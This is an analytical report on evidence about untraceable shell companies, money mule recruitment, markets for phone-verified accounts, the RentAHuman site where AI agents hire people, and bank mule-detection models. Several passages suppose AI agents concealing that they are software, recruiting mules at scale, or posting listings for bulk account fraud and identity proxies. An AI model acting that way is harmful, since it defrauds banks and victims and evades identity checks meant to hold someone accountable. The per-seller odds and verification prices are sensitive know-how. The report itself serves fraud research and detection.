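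The lower figure is the useful one for someone who is shopping around. Findley and colleagues convert it into the average number of sellers a customer must approach to get one untraceable offer, which was 11 in the earlier round and 10 in the later one. If every email has an independent 8.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one such offer after *n* emails is 1 − 0.913ⁿ, or 63% after 11 emails and 90% after 25. A person might lose patience before then, but sending another email with software costs almost nothing.

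Identification requirements affect an AI agent differently from a human customer. The agent can deal directly with a seller that asks for no documents, but a seller that asks for a passport will stop it only if it has nobody willing to supply a genuine one. The share of compliant sellers therefore measures how often an agent would need an intermediary, not how often an intermediary would fail.

The results supported Sharman's finding about rich countries. To get one offer of an untraceable company, a customer had to approach, on average, more than 25 sellers in offshore centres, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. American sellers ignored 78% of the emails, but 274 of their 660 replies (42%) offered a company without identification. *Anonymous shell companies*, by the same team (Allred, Findley and colleagues), analysed 1,639 firms in 176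 countries and also found OECD firms less compliant.

The later round looks slightly worse than the earlier one. Full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6% of emails, and offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10%. The samples are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the changes, but the two groups of sellers differed because the team searched more thoroughly the second time, some firms had closed, and others had entered the business. Findley and colleagues rightly put little weight on the change. Their claim that a decade of new rules had produced no visible improvement is better supported. Several countries have changed their rules on nominees and company registers since 2021, so neither column describes today's market.

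All these figures count offers. A seller that asks for nothing by email may still require a passport on the order form, and sellers that do ask for a passport may never check it closely. The sellers also presumably thought they were writing to a human. An agent that concealed what it was could send the same email, but the experiment can't show how sellers would respond to an agent that said it was software.

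### What random assignment adds

The team randomly assigned each seller a version of the email. This supports conclusions about cause and effect that bank files and police records can't support, however many there are.

Business records might show customers from very corrupt countries facing tougher identity checks for several reasons. Sellers might be stricter with those customers, those customers might prefer large, well-known firms that are strict with everyone, or the records might leave out applicants who gave up. These explanations are hard to separate when customers choose the firm. A lottery that decides which firm gets which version of an email removes that choice. Each group then has roughly the same mix of strict and lax firms, and of any other differences between firms, including ones nobody thought to measure. If one version gets a different response, by more than luck would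 explain, the wording caused it.

The baseline email came from a supposed citizen of a small, rich country with little corruption. In the "corruption" version, the sender worked in government procurement in a highly corrupt country. In the "terrorism" version, he was a citizen of one of four countries associated with terrorism and worked for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned FATF's identification rule or legal penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Zimmerman reports the following results for sellers outside the United States.

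| Version of the email | Emails sent | No answer | Authenticated ID required | No ID required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,118 | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% |
| Corruption | 429 | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% |
| Terrorism | 425 | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| FATF rule mentioned | 391 | 48.6% | 16.9% | 9.0% |
| Legal penalties mentioned | 383 | 49.6% | 15.9% | 7.6% |
| Extra payment offered | 381 | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% |

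The terrorism profile raised the share of unanswered emails by 13 percentage points, a gap that chance would almost never produce in groups of this size. It also reduced offers without ID from 8.7% to 5.4%, a drop that chance alone would produce about one time in 30. In the United States, it reduced them from 11.1% to 5.8%. Fewer sellers replied to the corruption profile, but neither that profile nor a mention of FATF's rule had a visible effect on how many offered an untraceable company. Offering extra money didn't help the customer. Offers fell from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that drop could be chance.

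When the customer fit the terrorism profile, more sellers outside the United States ignored him, and the share that asked for authenticated ID fell from 18.9% to 15.3%. Zimmerman says the profile improved compliance among these sellers, but her table suggests that they were avoiding the customer rather than checking him more carefully. Ignoring him protects the individual seller but leaves him free to try the next one. American sellers responded in much the same way when the email mentioned that the tax authority, the IRS, enforces disclosure rules. Offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, silence increased, and requests for authenticated ID stayed close to zero.

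Findley and colleagues summarise both rounds by saying that sellers are largely insensitive to risk. This fits the results for the corruption profile well, but it understates how sellers responded to the terrorism profile, where a few words about the sender's background cut untraceable offers by more than a third.

Only the wording of the email was randomly assigned, not the sellers' countries, so the gap between offshore centres and the OECD can't be attributed to any particular cause. The same paper compares each country's formal rules in 2010 with its sellers' behaviour. The rules account for about 17% of the variation between countries (an r² of 0.17), which the paper calls a relatively strong relationship, though that seems generous. The correlation also can't show whether strict rules make sellers careful or whether governments find strict rules easier to pass where sellers are already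 careful.

### Asking banks for accounts

In the group's next experiment, reported in *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies, rather than only inventing customers, and asked all the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. According to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), they used 12 companies and sent requests to 5,000 banks and to 7,000 firms that set up companies and arrange accounts for them.

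The researchers signalled risk through each company's place of incorporation. They used the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles for secrecy, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh for corruption, Pakistan for terrorist financing, and Australia and New Zealand as the harmless baseline. They also varied the annual revenue each company claimed, from $500,000 to $30 million.

Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely than safe ones, but they barely did. They more often ignored or refused companies with the terrorism signal. They replied about as often to companies with an address in a tax haven, but those replies followed the identification rules less often. A company that claimed $30 million in revenue fared about as well as one that claimed $500,000.

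Findley and colleagues compare three explanations. If banks weighed risk against reward, both should have affected their answers. Behavioural economics, which allows for predictable errors of judgement, would in some cases have led the researchers to expect larger effects than they saw. The results may fit best with the third, that banks follow organisational routines whoever is asking. This is plausible for a first reply to an unsolicited email, which may well be a standard text, but less obviously true of the compliance officers who look at an application later.

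About a third of the replies that asked for more documents didn't specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner. As ICIJ points out, papers for any representative of the company would have satisfied such a request, so a nominee could send her own. A bank might still insist on identifying the owner before opening the account. Sharman's earlier purchases suggest that many would, since most of the sellers that gave him a company without identification required certified documents for the bank account.

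The researchers' evidence supports the claim that a bank's initial reply hardly depends on the customer's risk. This is narrower than their conclusion, reported by ICIJ, that the risk-based system is broken. A bank that sends a friendly email may still refuse to open an account, and the experiment didn't measure how banks monitor accounts once they are in use.

*Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia* (2024) describes the same approach with names that should raise an alert. The researchers posed as individual Russian officials on sanctions lists, before and after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, to learn whether such people could still set up companies and open accounts. This is a good test of name screening, but a money mule or nominee is useful because her name is on no list. The invasion also changed much more than the sanctions, so comparing the two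 periods can't isolate the effect of sanctions as random assignment could.

All of these studies deceived the people who answered the emails. Findley and colleagues defend this as "studying up", meaning research that holds rich and powerful institutions to account. That defence works for banks but is harder to apply to 18-year-olds who might be short of money.

### Mock advertisements for money mules

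In *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2022) ran Instagram advertisements offering money for the use of a bank card, to find out how many young people would respond to a mule recruiter. Anyone who clicked to make contact landed on a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign. The team collected no personal information, and a university ethics board had approved the design.

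The advertisements came in three versions that differed by one sentence, which promised large sums, suggested that other people had already done it, or claimed that it was legal. Each version ran in Instagram's main feed and in Stories, where posts disappear after a day, and targeted users aged 18 to 25 in six Dutch municipalities. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign individual users at random, so the team randomly assigned 84 clusters of postcodes instead. The team calls the study a quasi-experiment.

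The team ran two 19-day Instagram campaigns between December 2021 and February 2022. For one, it set Instagram to show the advertisement once each to as many people as possible. For the other, it set Instagram to maximise clicks, with no limit on repeat showings.

| | Campaign set for reach | Campaign set for clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Users reached | 55,160 | 37,803 |
| Times shown | 56,118 | 161,567 |
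| Users who clicked | 136 (0.25%) | 770 (2.04%) |
| Click rate, "large sums" | 0.30% | 2.36% |
| Click rate, "it is legal" | 0.27% | 2.14% |
| Click rate, "others have done it" | 0.16% | 1.63% |

The click rate was about eight times as high in the second campaign. Users in that campaign saw the advertisement 4.3 times on average, while clicks per showing only doubled. Repetition therefore probably explains most of the increase, and Instagram's targeting of users likely to click may explain the rest. A click cost about €12 in the campaign set for reach and €6 in the other.

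Bekkers and colleagues conclude that about 1% of young Instagram users are interested in earning money with their bank card. They divided 906 clicks by 92,963 users across two campaigns with very different settings, and other settings would have given a different number. The figure of up to 3% in their abstract comes from the most responsive group, users who saw the "large sums" version in Stories during the second campaign.

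A click is also weak evidence that someone would commit a crime. The team acknowledges that some people click out of curiosity or by accident, and that some accounts are bots. Nobody had the chance to hand over a bank card, so the study can't show how many would have. A recruiter may not need many, though. If one clicker in 50 had handed one over (a made-up rate), the 906 clicks would have produced about 18 bank accounts.

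In both campaigns, the "others have done it" version did significantly worse than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. The team suggests that most young people don't yet see lending out an account as normal, but that many may not know it is illegal. Men clicked more often than women.

These comparisons are weaker than the ones between emails to company sellers. The statistical tests treated users as independent, but the team had assigned whole postcodes and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the differences are less certain than the tests suggest. Instagram's software also chose which users in each postcode saw the advertisement. Bekkers and colleagues reply that every version was shown through the same algorithm. But an algorithm that selects likely clickers can find different people for different texts, so a version's click rate partly reflects its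 audience. The same version came last both times, which is some reassurance.

Bekkers also surveyed more than 3,000 young people about their views and experiences of money muling, according to VU Amsterdam. He says many mules don't realise they will be held accountable, which fits the response to the claim of legality. He recommends awareness campaigns that make the risk of getting caught more vivid.

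The mock advertisements imitated only one way in which people become mules. The mules interviewed for *Lived experiences of money muling*, a British government study, had become involved through job advertisements, social media, or people they knew, such as colleagues and partners. People will often do things for a colleague that they wouldn't do in response to an advertisement, so click rates are weak evidence of how someone would respond to a request from a person they trust. To a contractor, an AI agent that has sent her work and paid her on time for several months is much more like a colleague than an advertisement.

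## Market measurements: what a borrowed name or a hired person costs

A contractor's trust takes months of paid work to build, so a controller in a hurry may prefer to buy from strangers who already sell things like a registered account, the use of a bank account or an hour of errands. Prices that researchers have collected in several of these markets range from a few cents for a text message that verifies a social media account to $150 for a verified account on a financial platform.

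Researchers get these prices in three main ways. They can use software to copy sellers' advertisements, which is cheap enough to do every day and so shows trends in asking prices. They can buy a sample of the goods and count how many arrive, work and last. Or they can read a marketplace's records through its API, an interface that lets software query the site directly. Those records sometimes include details that ordinary visitors don't see, such as how the person who posted a job logged in.

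### Accounts verified by phone

Many online services text a code to a phone number and won't open an account until the applicant enters it. The check works mainly by adding cost, since phone numbers are supposed to be harder to get than email addresses, which anyone can create in bulk for almost nothing. Merchants who get past the check sell "phone-verified accounts".

In the standard early study, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues followed the trade in Google accounts for ten months. They tracked the prices advertised by 14 merchants and bought 2,217 accounts from seven of them. Prices ran from $85 to $500 per thousand. Every account worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month, so a buyer who needed a thousand accounts to last that long would have had to buy about 3,100. Yahoo and Mail.ru accounts cost $8 and $5 per thousand,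 which gives some idea of how much the phone check added to the price.

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (2014) reports that the price of Google accounts fell by 30–40% halfway through the study. It links the fall to free internet-phone services, which made phone numbers cost almost nothing, and to short-lived Indian and Indonesian numbers that probably came from people paid to verify accounts by hand. Google then penalised the phone carriers that merchants abused most, and prices recovered. When the team bought another 2,478 accounts, the share that relied on the most abused carrier had dropped from 80% to 12%, because merchants had moved to other carriers. The penalties made accounts more expensive but did not end the supply, and a year later Google (2015) was still quoting a market price of about $170 per thousand.

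Thomas and colleagues also found a marketplace where phone owners listed their own numbers and passed on codes for about 20 cents each. The phone owner's role as an intermediary is minimal, since she relays one message and has no further part in the account.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks recent prices for text-message verification on more than 500 platforms in every country. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the team identified 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most traffic, and calculates the index from four of them at a time. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

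| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Prices vary so widely that a single "typical" price means little. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index puts it at around 50 cents, while The Jerusalem Post reports that most phone numbers cost less than 30 cents.

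The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. This is plausible, but a comparison between countries can't rule out other causes. Changes in the law should provide better evidence. Britain legislated against SIM farms (banks of SIM cards that receive codes in bulk) in April 2025. Vendors stopped selling Russian registrations that September, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, but vendors based in Russia still sell registrations for other countries.

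The team's test purchases show that listed prices can understate the cost of a working account. Attempts to verify American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% with another. If a code costs 26 cents and the vendor charges for failures, a working account costs an average of $1.24 from the first vendor and at most 29 cents from the second.

Prices seem to respond to demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Facebook and Instagram prices showed no such pattern. The researchers' explanation is that WhatsApp and Telegram users can see which country a number comes from, so anyone running an influence campaign needs local numbers.

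Accounts bought this way are easily lost, because platforms often disable them and the buyer doesn't keep the phone number. In the Google study, merchants typically had access to a number for less than an hour, so a buyer probably can't get a second verification code if one is required later. A bank account in a real person's name is much harder to buy but much more durable, because its holder can answer the bank's calls and show her passport again.

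### Why mules are scarcer than passwords

Some recruiters keep a stock of money mules and sell other criminals the use of the mules' accounts, which is known as mule-as-a-service. There seems to be no public price index for it. Most of the available figures come from security firms, which have an interest in making the problem look large, and from journalists. The most useful analysis is an economic argument that two Microsoft researchers set out in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and developed in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

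Florêncio and Herley argue that it must be hard to make untraceable, irreversible online transfers with a password alone. Under Regulation E, an American rule, a consumer who promptly reports an unauthorised electronic transfer loses at most $50, and most banks promise more than the rule requires. Banks could hardly offer this guarantee if any customer could easily send her savings untraceably to a second account of her own, blame a thief and collect a refund.

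A thief with a stolen password can make only transfers that the bank can undo. He needs somebody to accept one and send the money on in a form the bank can't undo, which in 2011 usually meant showing identification and signing at a counter. In one example, the thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps the advertised $900 commission and wires him $8,100. When the victim complains, her bank restores her $9,000 and recovers it from the mule, who loses the $8,100 she sent to the thief. If the mule can't repay the money, a bank bears the loss.

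In this view, the number of thefts depends on how many mules a gang can recruit, so extra passwords are worth little. Florêncio and Herley point out that stolen bank logins sold for 5% of the account balance or less. A thief who could empty a $5,000 account himself would be unlikely to sell the login for $5. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 bank logins in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. They calculate that using them all would require about as many mules, at one transfer per mule.

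The one-transfer figure comes from the journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Cisco, which sells network security products, claimed in 2010 that stolen logins might outnumber available mule capacity by 10,000 to one. That is a vendor's upper estimate and therefore weak evidence, but the argument would hold even if the ratio were far smaller.

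Low password prices have other possible explanations, though. Florêncio and Herley had argued earlier that buyers wouldn't pay much for anything in these markets because cheats were so common. They also name banks' fraud detection as a possible bottleneck. In practice this is hard to separate from a shortage of mules, because gangs have to keep recruiting when banks freeze accounts quickly.

The payment system has also changed. Instant bank transfers are hard to reverse, cryptocurrency gives thieves another way to move money out, and many victims are now tricked into sending the money themselves. An instant transfer still has to arrive in an account under somebody's name, so thieves still need mules for much of this fraud, but the mules no longer have to turn reversible payments into irreversible ones. The argument is best read as explaining why a usable account in a real person's name is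 worth more than a login, not as estimating today's shortage of mules.

If the shortage of mules comes from the difficulty of recruiting them, an AI agent could ease it. Florêncio and Herley observed that thieves could steal passwords in bulk but couldn't recruit people that way, and software that can hold thousands of conversations at once might change that. An agent would do less to get banks to allow irreversible transfers. *Phishing and Money Mules* compares allowing one to making a loan, because the bank has to judge whether the customer could repay the money if the incoming payment proved fraudulent. A newly recruited mule with no savings is a poor risk.

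### RentAHuman in February 2026

RentAHuman, a site where AI agents can hire people, is the closest thing to a price list written for agents. An agent can search worker profiles, post a job and release payment from escrow. It connects through an API or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking AI models to outside tools. The site launched in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks.

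Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, analysed the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Each record included an identifier showing how the poster had connected. People using the ordinary website posted 204, while 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP listings, 32.7% of the total, programmatic.

Several patterns suggest that software wrote many of the 99. The median gap between consecutive posts was four minutes on the programmatic channels and 34 minutes on the website. One MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, under three different display names. Some posters told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's computer, a mistake more likely to come from a program than from a person.

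Mehta and Deshkumar each independently labelled every listing as security-relevant or not. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They also sorted the abuse into six classes.

| Class | Listings | Median offer per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and confirm its opening hours |
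| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Create Gmail accounts in bulk |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow a page |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link and pass its identity check |
| Identity proxy | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews as somebody else |
| Login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |

The study's best-known figure, $25 per worker, is the median price across all the listings, excluding two joke offers of around a million dollars. The abstract incorrectly presents it as the price of abuse. In four of the six abuse classes, the median was $13 or less.

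The listing closest to borrowing a name offered $150 in cryptocurrency for each verified account on a financial platform, and 35 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar call it textbook mule recruitment, which seems fair if the worker was to hand the account over. The referral listings paid only $3 to $5 for somebody to pass an identity check in her own name, presumably because the poster wanted only the referral bonus and she could keep the account. If so, most of the $150 was for giving up control of the account, not for passing the identity check.

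Some posters offered $12 to $15 for a new Gmail account, 70 to 90 times the bulk price that Google had quoted in 2015. They may not have known where to buy accounts wholesale, or they may have wanted accounts that real Americans had opened.

The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, since a single listing can seek hundreds. The study's table by channel records hires for 0.8% of those places, with rates of 1.1% for listings from the website, 0.4% for the API and 0.3% for MCP.

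Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules. Six matched wording that suggested bulk account creation, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, login codes, impersonation or paid follows. The seventh flagged listings for many workers at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar counted 51 of them as abuse and one as a false positive.

### Testing the February study

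"Programmatic" refers to how a poster connected to the site and gives little indication of who made the decisions. A person can write a script that uses an API key, or tell an assistant exactly what to post, while an agent that operates a web browser would count as a website user. The site's own labels did not help, because the poster was labeled human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 programmatic ones. Those 99 listings came from only 28 identifiers, so a few enthusiasts could have produced most of them. The poster who offered $60 an hour for an interview impersonator used the ordinary website.

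The definition of abuse is broad, so the count of abusive listings is a poor measure of how much serious abuse there was. Seven of the 12 listings in the largest class came from the system that had people phone a library about its opening hours. Both coders also marked an errand in Barcelona as security-relevant, though the agent, in the listing Krook quotes, only asked for someone to bring "my human David" a cold Pepsi. Another listing in the same class is more worrying, since it asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

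Several of the figures don't agree with one another:

- The six classes add up to 35 listings, and two of those may be double-counted, yet the rules catch 51 cases of abuse. The rule about many workers at a low price alone accounts for 34 of the 51. At least five of the 35 classified listings sought only one worker, so that rule can't have caught more than 30 of them. Some of the abuse it caught must lie outside the six classes, and the study doesn't say what it was.
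- The text gives 50,953 applications and the table gives 29,953. The table's rows add up to its total, and its conversion rates match, so the lower figure is probably right.
- The text says that 97.4% of listings were wholly or partly filled, although 168 of the 303 were still open. The percentage seems to come from dividing 295 filled places by 303 listings. Dividing by the 12,049 places gives 2.4%, which is still three times the table's 0.8%.

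The fill rate is therefore uncertain, but it is close to zero either way. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that posters were getting work for free. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, sent proof and never heard back. They also note that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no worker on record. But one unpaid application can't establish a pattern, and some posters may have given up and closed the job, or hired someone outside the site, where the records wouldn't show it.

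The screening result is weaker than it looks because Mehta and Deshkumar labelled 303 listings, wrote the rules, and then tested the rules on the same listings. They also rechecked two borderline cases that the rules had flagged, confirmed both as abuse, and did not count obvious test posts and spam as false positives. The result still shows that simple filters could have caught crude listings that stayed up for their full run. Measuring how well the rules work would require testing them on new listings labelled by other people.

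### RentAHuman since February

A larger study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, to find out what workers had to reveal or do to prove they had finished a job. About a fifth were promotions, offers of service or posts without a task, which left 779 real jobs. Posters had already cancelled 404 of them.

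Nearly 31% of the jobs required something that identified the individual worker, and 24% required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. Workers on the site therefore routinely had to attach their names or accounts to a stranger's task. The identifying information wasn't necessarily a passport, and asking for it doesn't show that a poster meant harm, since a client may reasonably want to know who did the work.

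By May the site had labels marking some posters as agents or bots. These posters listed 72 of the jobs, one of them on the rival site Human Pages, under 20 display names. Three quarters of those jobs involved physical action, compared with 45% of the jobs from posters labelled human. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis, because the labels are unverified and a single category, research fieldwork, accounted for 30 of the 72 jobs. The 72 can't be compared with February's 99 to show a decline, because the May figure is based on labels and the February figure on connections.

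YeckehZaare's automated first pass, which used keyword rules, found only 10.4% of the jobs that human coders eventually marked as requiring proof of identity. This isn't a direct test of the seven filters, because those rules targeted requirements rather than abuse, but it shows how badly keyword matching can do when different people write the rules and label the data.

Rival sites had almost no listings. Human Pages had one in May and none open in August, while GoHireHumans went from none to four. By early December RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but its home page did not show how many jobs had been completed. Neither study covered private messages or payments, so there is still no good measure of how much work agents buy there. The few documented hires by AI-run businesses are known from individual reports.

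### What an advertised price says about supply

In 2011 Florêncio and Herley complained that nobody had published an observation of a single sale on the underground markets, only offers. Thomas and colleagues later provided that evidence for Google accounts by buying them, and the Cambridge team provided some for Facebook accounts. Similar evidence would be much harder to get for mule accounts, because a researcher who rented a stranger's bank account might well be committing an offence. As a result, mule account prices, which matter most for accounts that outlast revocation, are also the least tested.

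Vendors of text-message codes set their own prices, and since they are unlikely to ask for less than they could get, those prices are roughly a ceiling on what buyers pay for working codes. On RentAHuman, the buyer sets the price, which may be too low to attract anyone competent. The 35 applications for the $150 job show some interest at that price, but applying takes little more effort than clicking on a mock mule advertisement, and some of the applicants might have backed out once they learned what the job involved.

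A low price can also have opposite causes. Errands on RentAHuman were cheap at least partly because workers were plentiful, with about 45 registered for every place on offer in February. If Florêncio and Herley are right, stolen passwords were cheap because the mules needed to use them were scarce. The count of 539,000 registered workers is therefore very weak evidence of how many would lend a bank account, and a single offer of $150 is not enough to estimate that number.

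The price also excludes any losses after the sale. Someone paid $150 to open an account can still close it the next day or keep whatever arrives in it, so the real cost to a controller depends on how often holders do that.

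## Bank and police records on mule accounts and invented identities

Banks and police have counted some of the people they caught lending out their bank accounts. Their totals range from a few thousand to nearly three million, in large part because each organisation counts different things. The totals leave out undetected accounts and don't separate account holders who took instructions from an AI agent from those who took them from a person.

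### What the official counts include

Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates a recurring operation called the European Money Mule Action (EMMA). Banks and police forces compare cases for several weeks and then publish how many mules and recruiters they identified. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* gives the results of the ninth edition, in 2023.

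Two British counts of mule activity measure different things. Cifas, a non-profit fraud prevention service, runs the National Fraud Database, where member firms file cases about customers who misuse their own accounts. Its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) covers filings in the first half of 2026. Rowe's *FCA on money mules* reports that the financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), looked instead at how many mules 25 firms had "offboarded", or dropped as customers.

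*More than €44m laundered through money mule accounts in three years* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports cases and sums from FraudSMART, the Irish banking federation's awareness programme. India's cybercrime centre, I4C, shares a registry of suspect accounts with banks. *Fraudsters shift to India-based mule accounts to move stolen money* (ANI news agency, 2026) gives the registry's total of "layer 1" accounts, the first to receive a victim's money.

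| Source | Period | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA 9, 26 countries | Parts of June, October and November 2023 | 10,759 | People identified as mules |
| Cifas, UK | January to June 2026 | Over 13,000 | Cases that member firms filed |
| FCA, UK | January 2022 to September 2023 | 194,084 | Mules that 25 firms dropped |
| FraudSMART, Ireland | Three years to June 2024 | Almost 9,000 | Cases, involving over €44 million |
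| I4C, India | Up to 31 January 2026 | 2.737 million | First-layer accounts shared with banks |

These figures can't be used to rank countries because the sources count differently. A person with five accounts could be one mule in EMMA's count and five entries in the Indian registry, and a customer dropped by two British firms could count twice in the FCA's total.

A database can miss many mules that banks have already found. British firms reported only 37% of the 194,084 mules they dropped to the National Fraud Database, so about 122,000 people have no entry from the firm that dropped them. The reports come to roughly 41,000 a year, consistent with the more than 39,000 mule-linked accounts for 2022 in the FCA's *Proceeds of fraud* (2023). Firms say that criminal intent is hard to establish, according to Central Banking's *UK regulator says firms are under-reporting money mules*. It is reasonable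 not to file a case against someone who may have been duped for that reason, but the next bank then won't find that person in the database.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Cifas reports a 69% rise in muling cases between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and to a new filing category, "funds received – money muling", that Cifas introduced in 2025. A year earlier, filings had fallen by 17%. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that analysts thought the fall was caused by new guidance on treating vulnerable customers carefully, not by a decline in muling.

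The 69% rise also implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas recorded over 22,000 under the new category in all of 2025, so if the two figures count the same thing, around 14,000 were recorded in the second half. That would mean filings jumped when the category was introduced and have been roughly flat since.

EMMA's totals vary even more. The 2021 edition identified 18,351 mules with help from about 400 banks and other financial institutions, according to eucrim's *7th European Money Mule Action Concluded*. The 2023 edition had seven times as many institutions and found 41% fewer mules. The number of mules per recruiter fell from 57 in 2021 to about 39 in 2022 and 23 in 2023. This ratio probably depends more on which cases police pursued than on how many mules a recruiter typically manages.

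Identification seldom leads straight to arrest. In 2023 police arrested 1,013 people, equal to about 9% of the mules and recruiters they had identified, so the "jail time" in the European Banking Federation's title is an overstatement. *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023), from the Spanish banking association AEB, reports that the operation opened 4,659 investigations. In 2022 police identified fewer mules but arrested many more people, 2,469, according to the European Banking Federation.

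The sums laundered through Irish mule accounts have fallen. The €44 million averages almost €15 million a year. The banking federation, BPFI (2025), reported about €9.4 million for the 12 months to mid-2025, and *More than €7m laundered through money mule accounts in 12 months* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives the latest 12-month figure as just over €7 million. The fall could mean that mules are moving less money, that banks are blocking more of it, or that banks are noticing less of it.

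BPFI also reports that 27% of 18- to 24-year-olds would be likely to consider moving money through their account for someone else, far more than the 1% or so who clicked on the Dutch researchers' mock advertisements. But saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to doing it, and respondents may be thinking of a friend who needs a favour rather than a stranger on Instagram.

### Why one transfer looks ordinary

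Activity in a mule account can look like what many people do on payday. A payment the size of a month's salary arrives, most of it goes out the same day, and the customer withdraws the rest in cash. A bank that examines each transfer separately has little reason to stop any of them.

If, however, four customers at the same address do the same thing in the same week and all send the money to one company, the pattern is unusual even though each transfer looks ordinary. An account's history can be just as revealing, for instance when an account that has been nearly inactive for months suddenly receives a lot of money and sends out a similar amount.

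Banks have traditionally used fixed rules, such as an alert for any account that pays more than a set number of new recipients within a set number of days. A limit high enough to keep the number of alerts manageable misses mules. An account-level score instead combines many weak signs into one estimate of how likely the customer is to be a mule.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at OCBC, a Singapore bank. It calculates about 280 figures for each customer, most of them over the past 7, 30, 90 and 180 days. They include age, the number of accounts, the ratio of money in to money out, the last week's activity compared with the past six months, the number of different senders and recipients, and links to customers whom the bank has already reported as suspicious. A model trained on confirmed mules and cleared customers uses these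 figures to estimate the probability that a customer is a mule, and human analysts review the customers with the highest scores.

In four weeks of December 2025, the analysts confirmed 89% of the cases they reviewed as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of confirmed mules would have roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The difference is large, but it comes from one bank's before-and-after comparison over a short period.

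The 89% applies only to the top of the list. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100, so nobody knows how many mules were among the rest. Even among cases analysts had already reviewed, the model scored about one mule in five too low to trigger an alert.

The system also treats older customers as riskier, whereas 57% of Cifas's muling cases involve people under 30. Singapore's mules may really be older than Britain's, but both age profiles also partly reflect where people looked. OCBC's model learned from police seizure orders and analysts' earlier decisions, and Cifas relies on the cases its members choose to file. An investigator therefore shouldn't treat either profile as typical of mules in general.

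### A test on Indian accounts

Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, tested how much the network adds to mule detection. They used five years of Indian retail banking data released by the central bank's innovation hub, covering about 400 million transactions. After exclusions, 94,063 labelled accounts remained, of which 2.6% were confirmed mules.

Their model represents the bank's database as a diagram of dots and lines, much as the take-grant model represents access rights. Every account, transaction, customer, counterparty, branch, address and postal code is a dot, and a line joins any two that the database links. Two accounts with the same address are therefore two steps apart, and two accounts that paid the same company are four steps apart (account, transaction, company, transaction, account). The model scores each account using information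 from up to three steps away, including the account's own transactions, the companies and people on the other side of them, and other accounts at the same address.

Ahmad and Deodhar kept 14,110 accounts out of training, including 373 confirmed mules, and used them as the test. The model flagged 405 accounts.

- It was right about 337 of the 405, a precision of 83.2%.
- It caught 337 of the 373 mules, a recall of 90.3%.
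- It wrongly flagged 68 of the 13,737 other accounts, a false-alarm rate of 0.50%.

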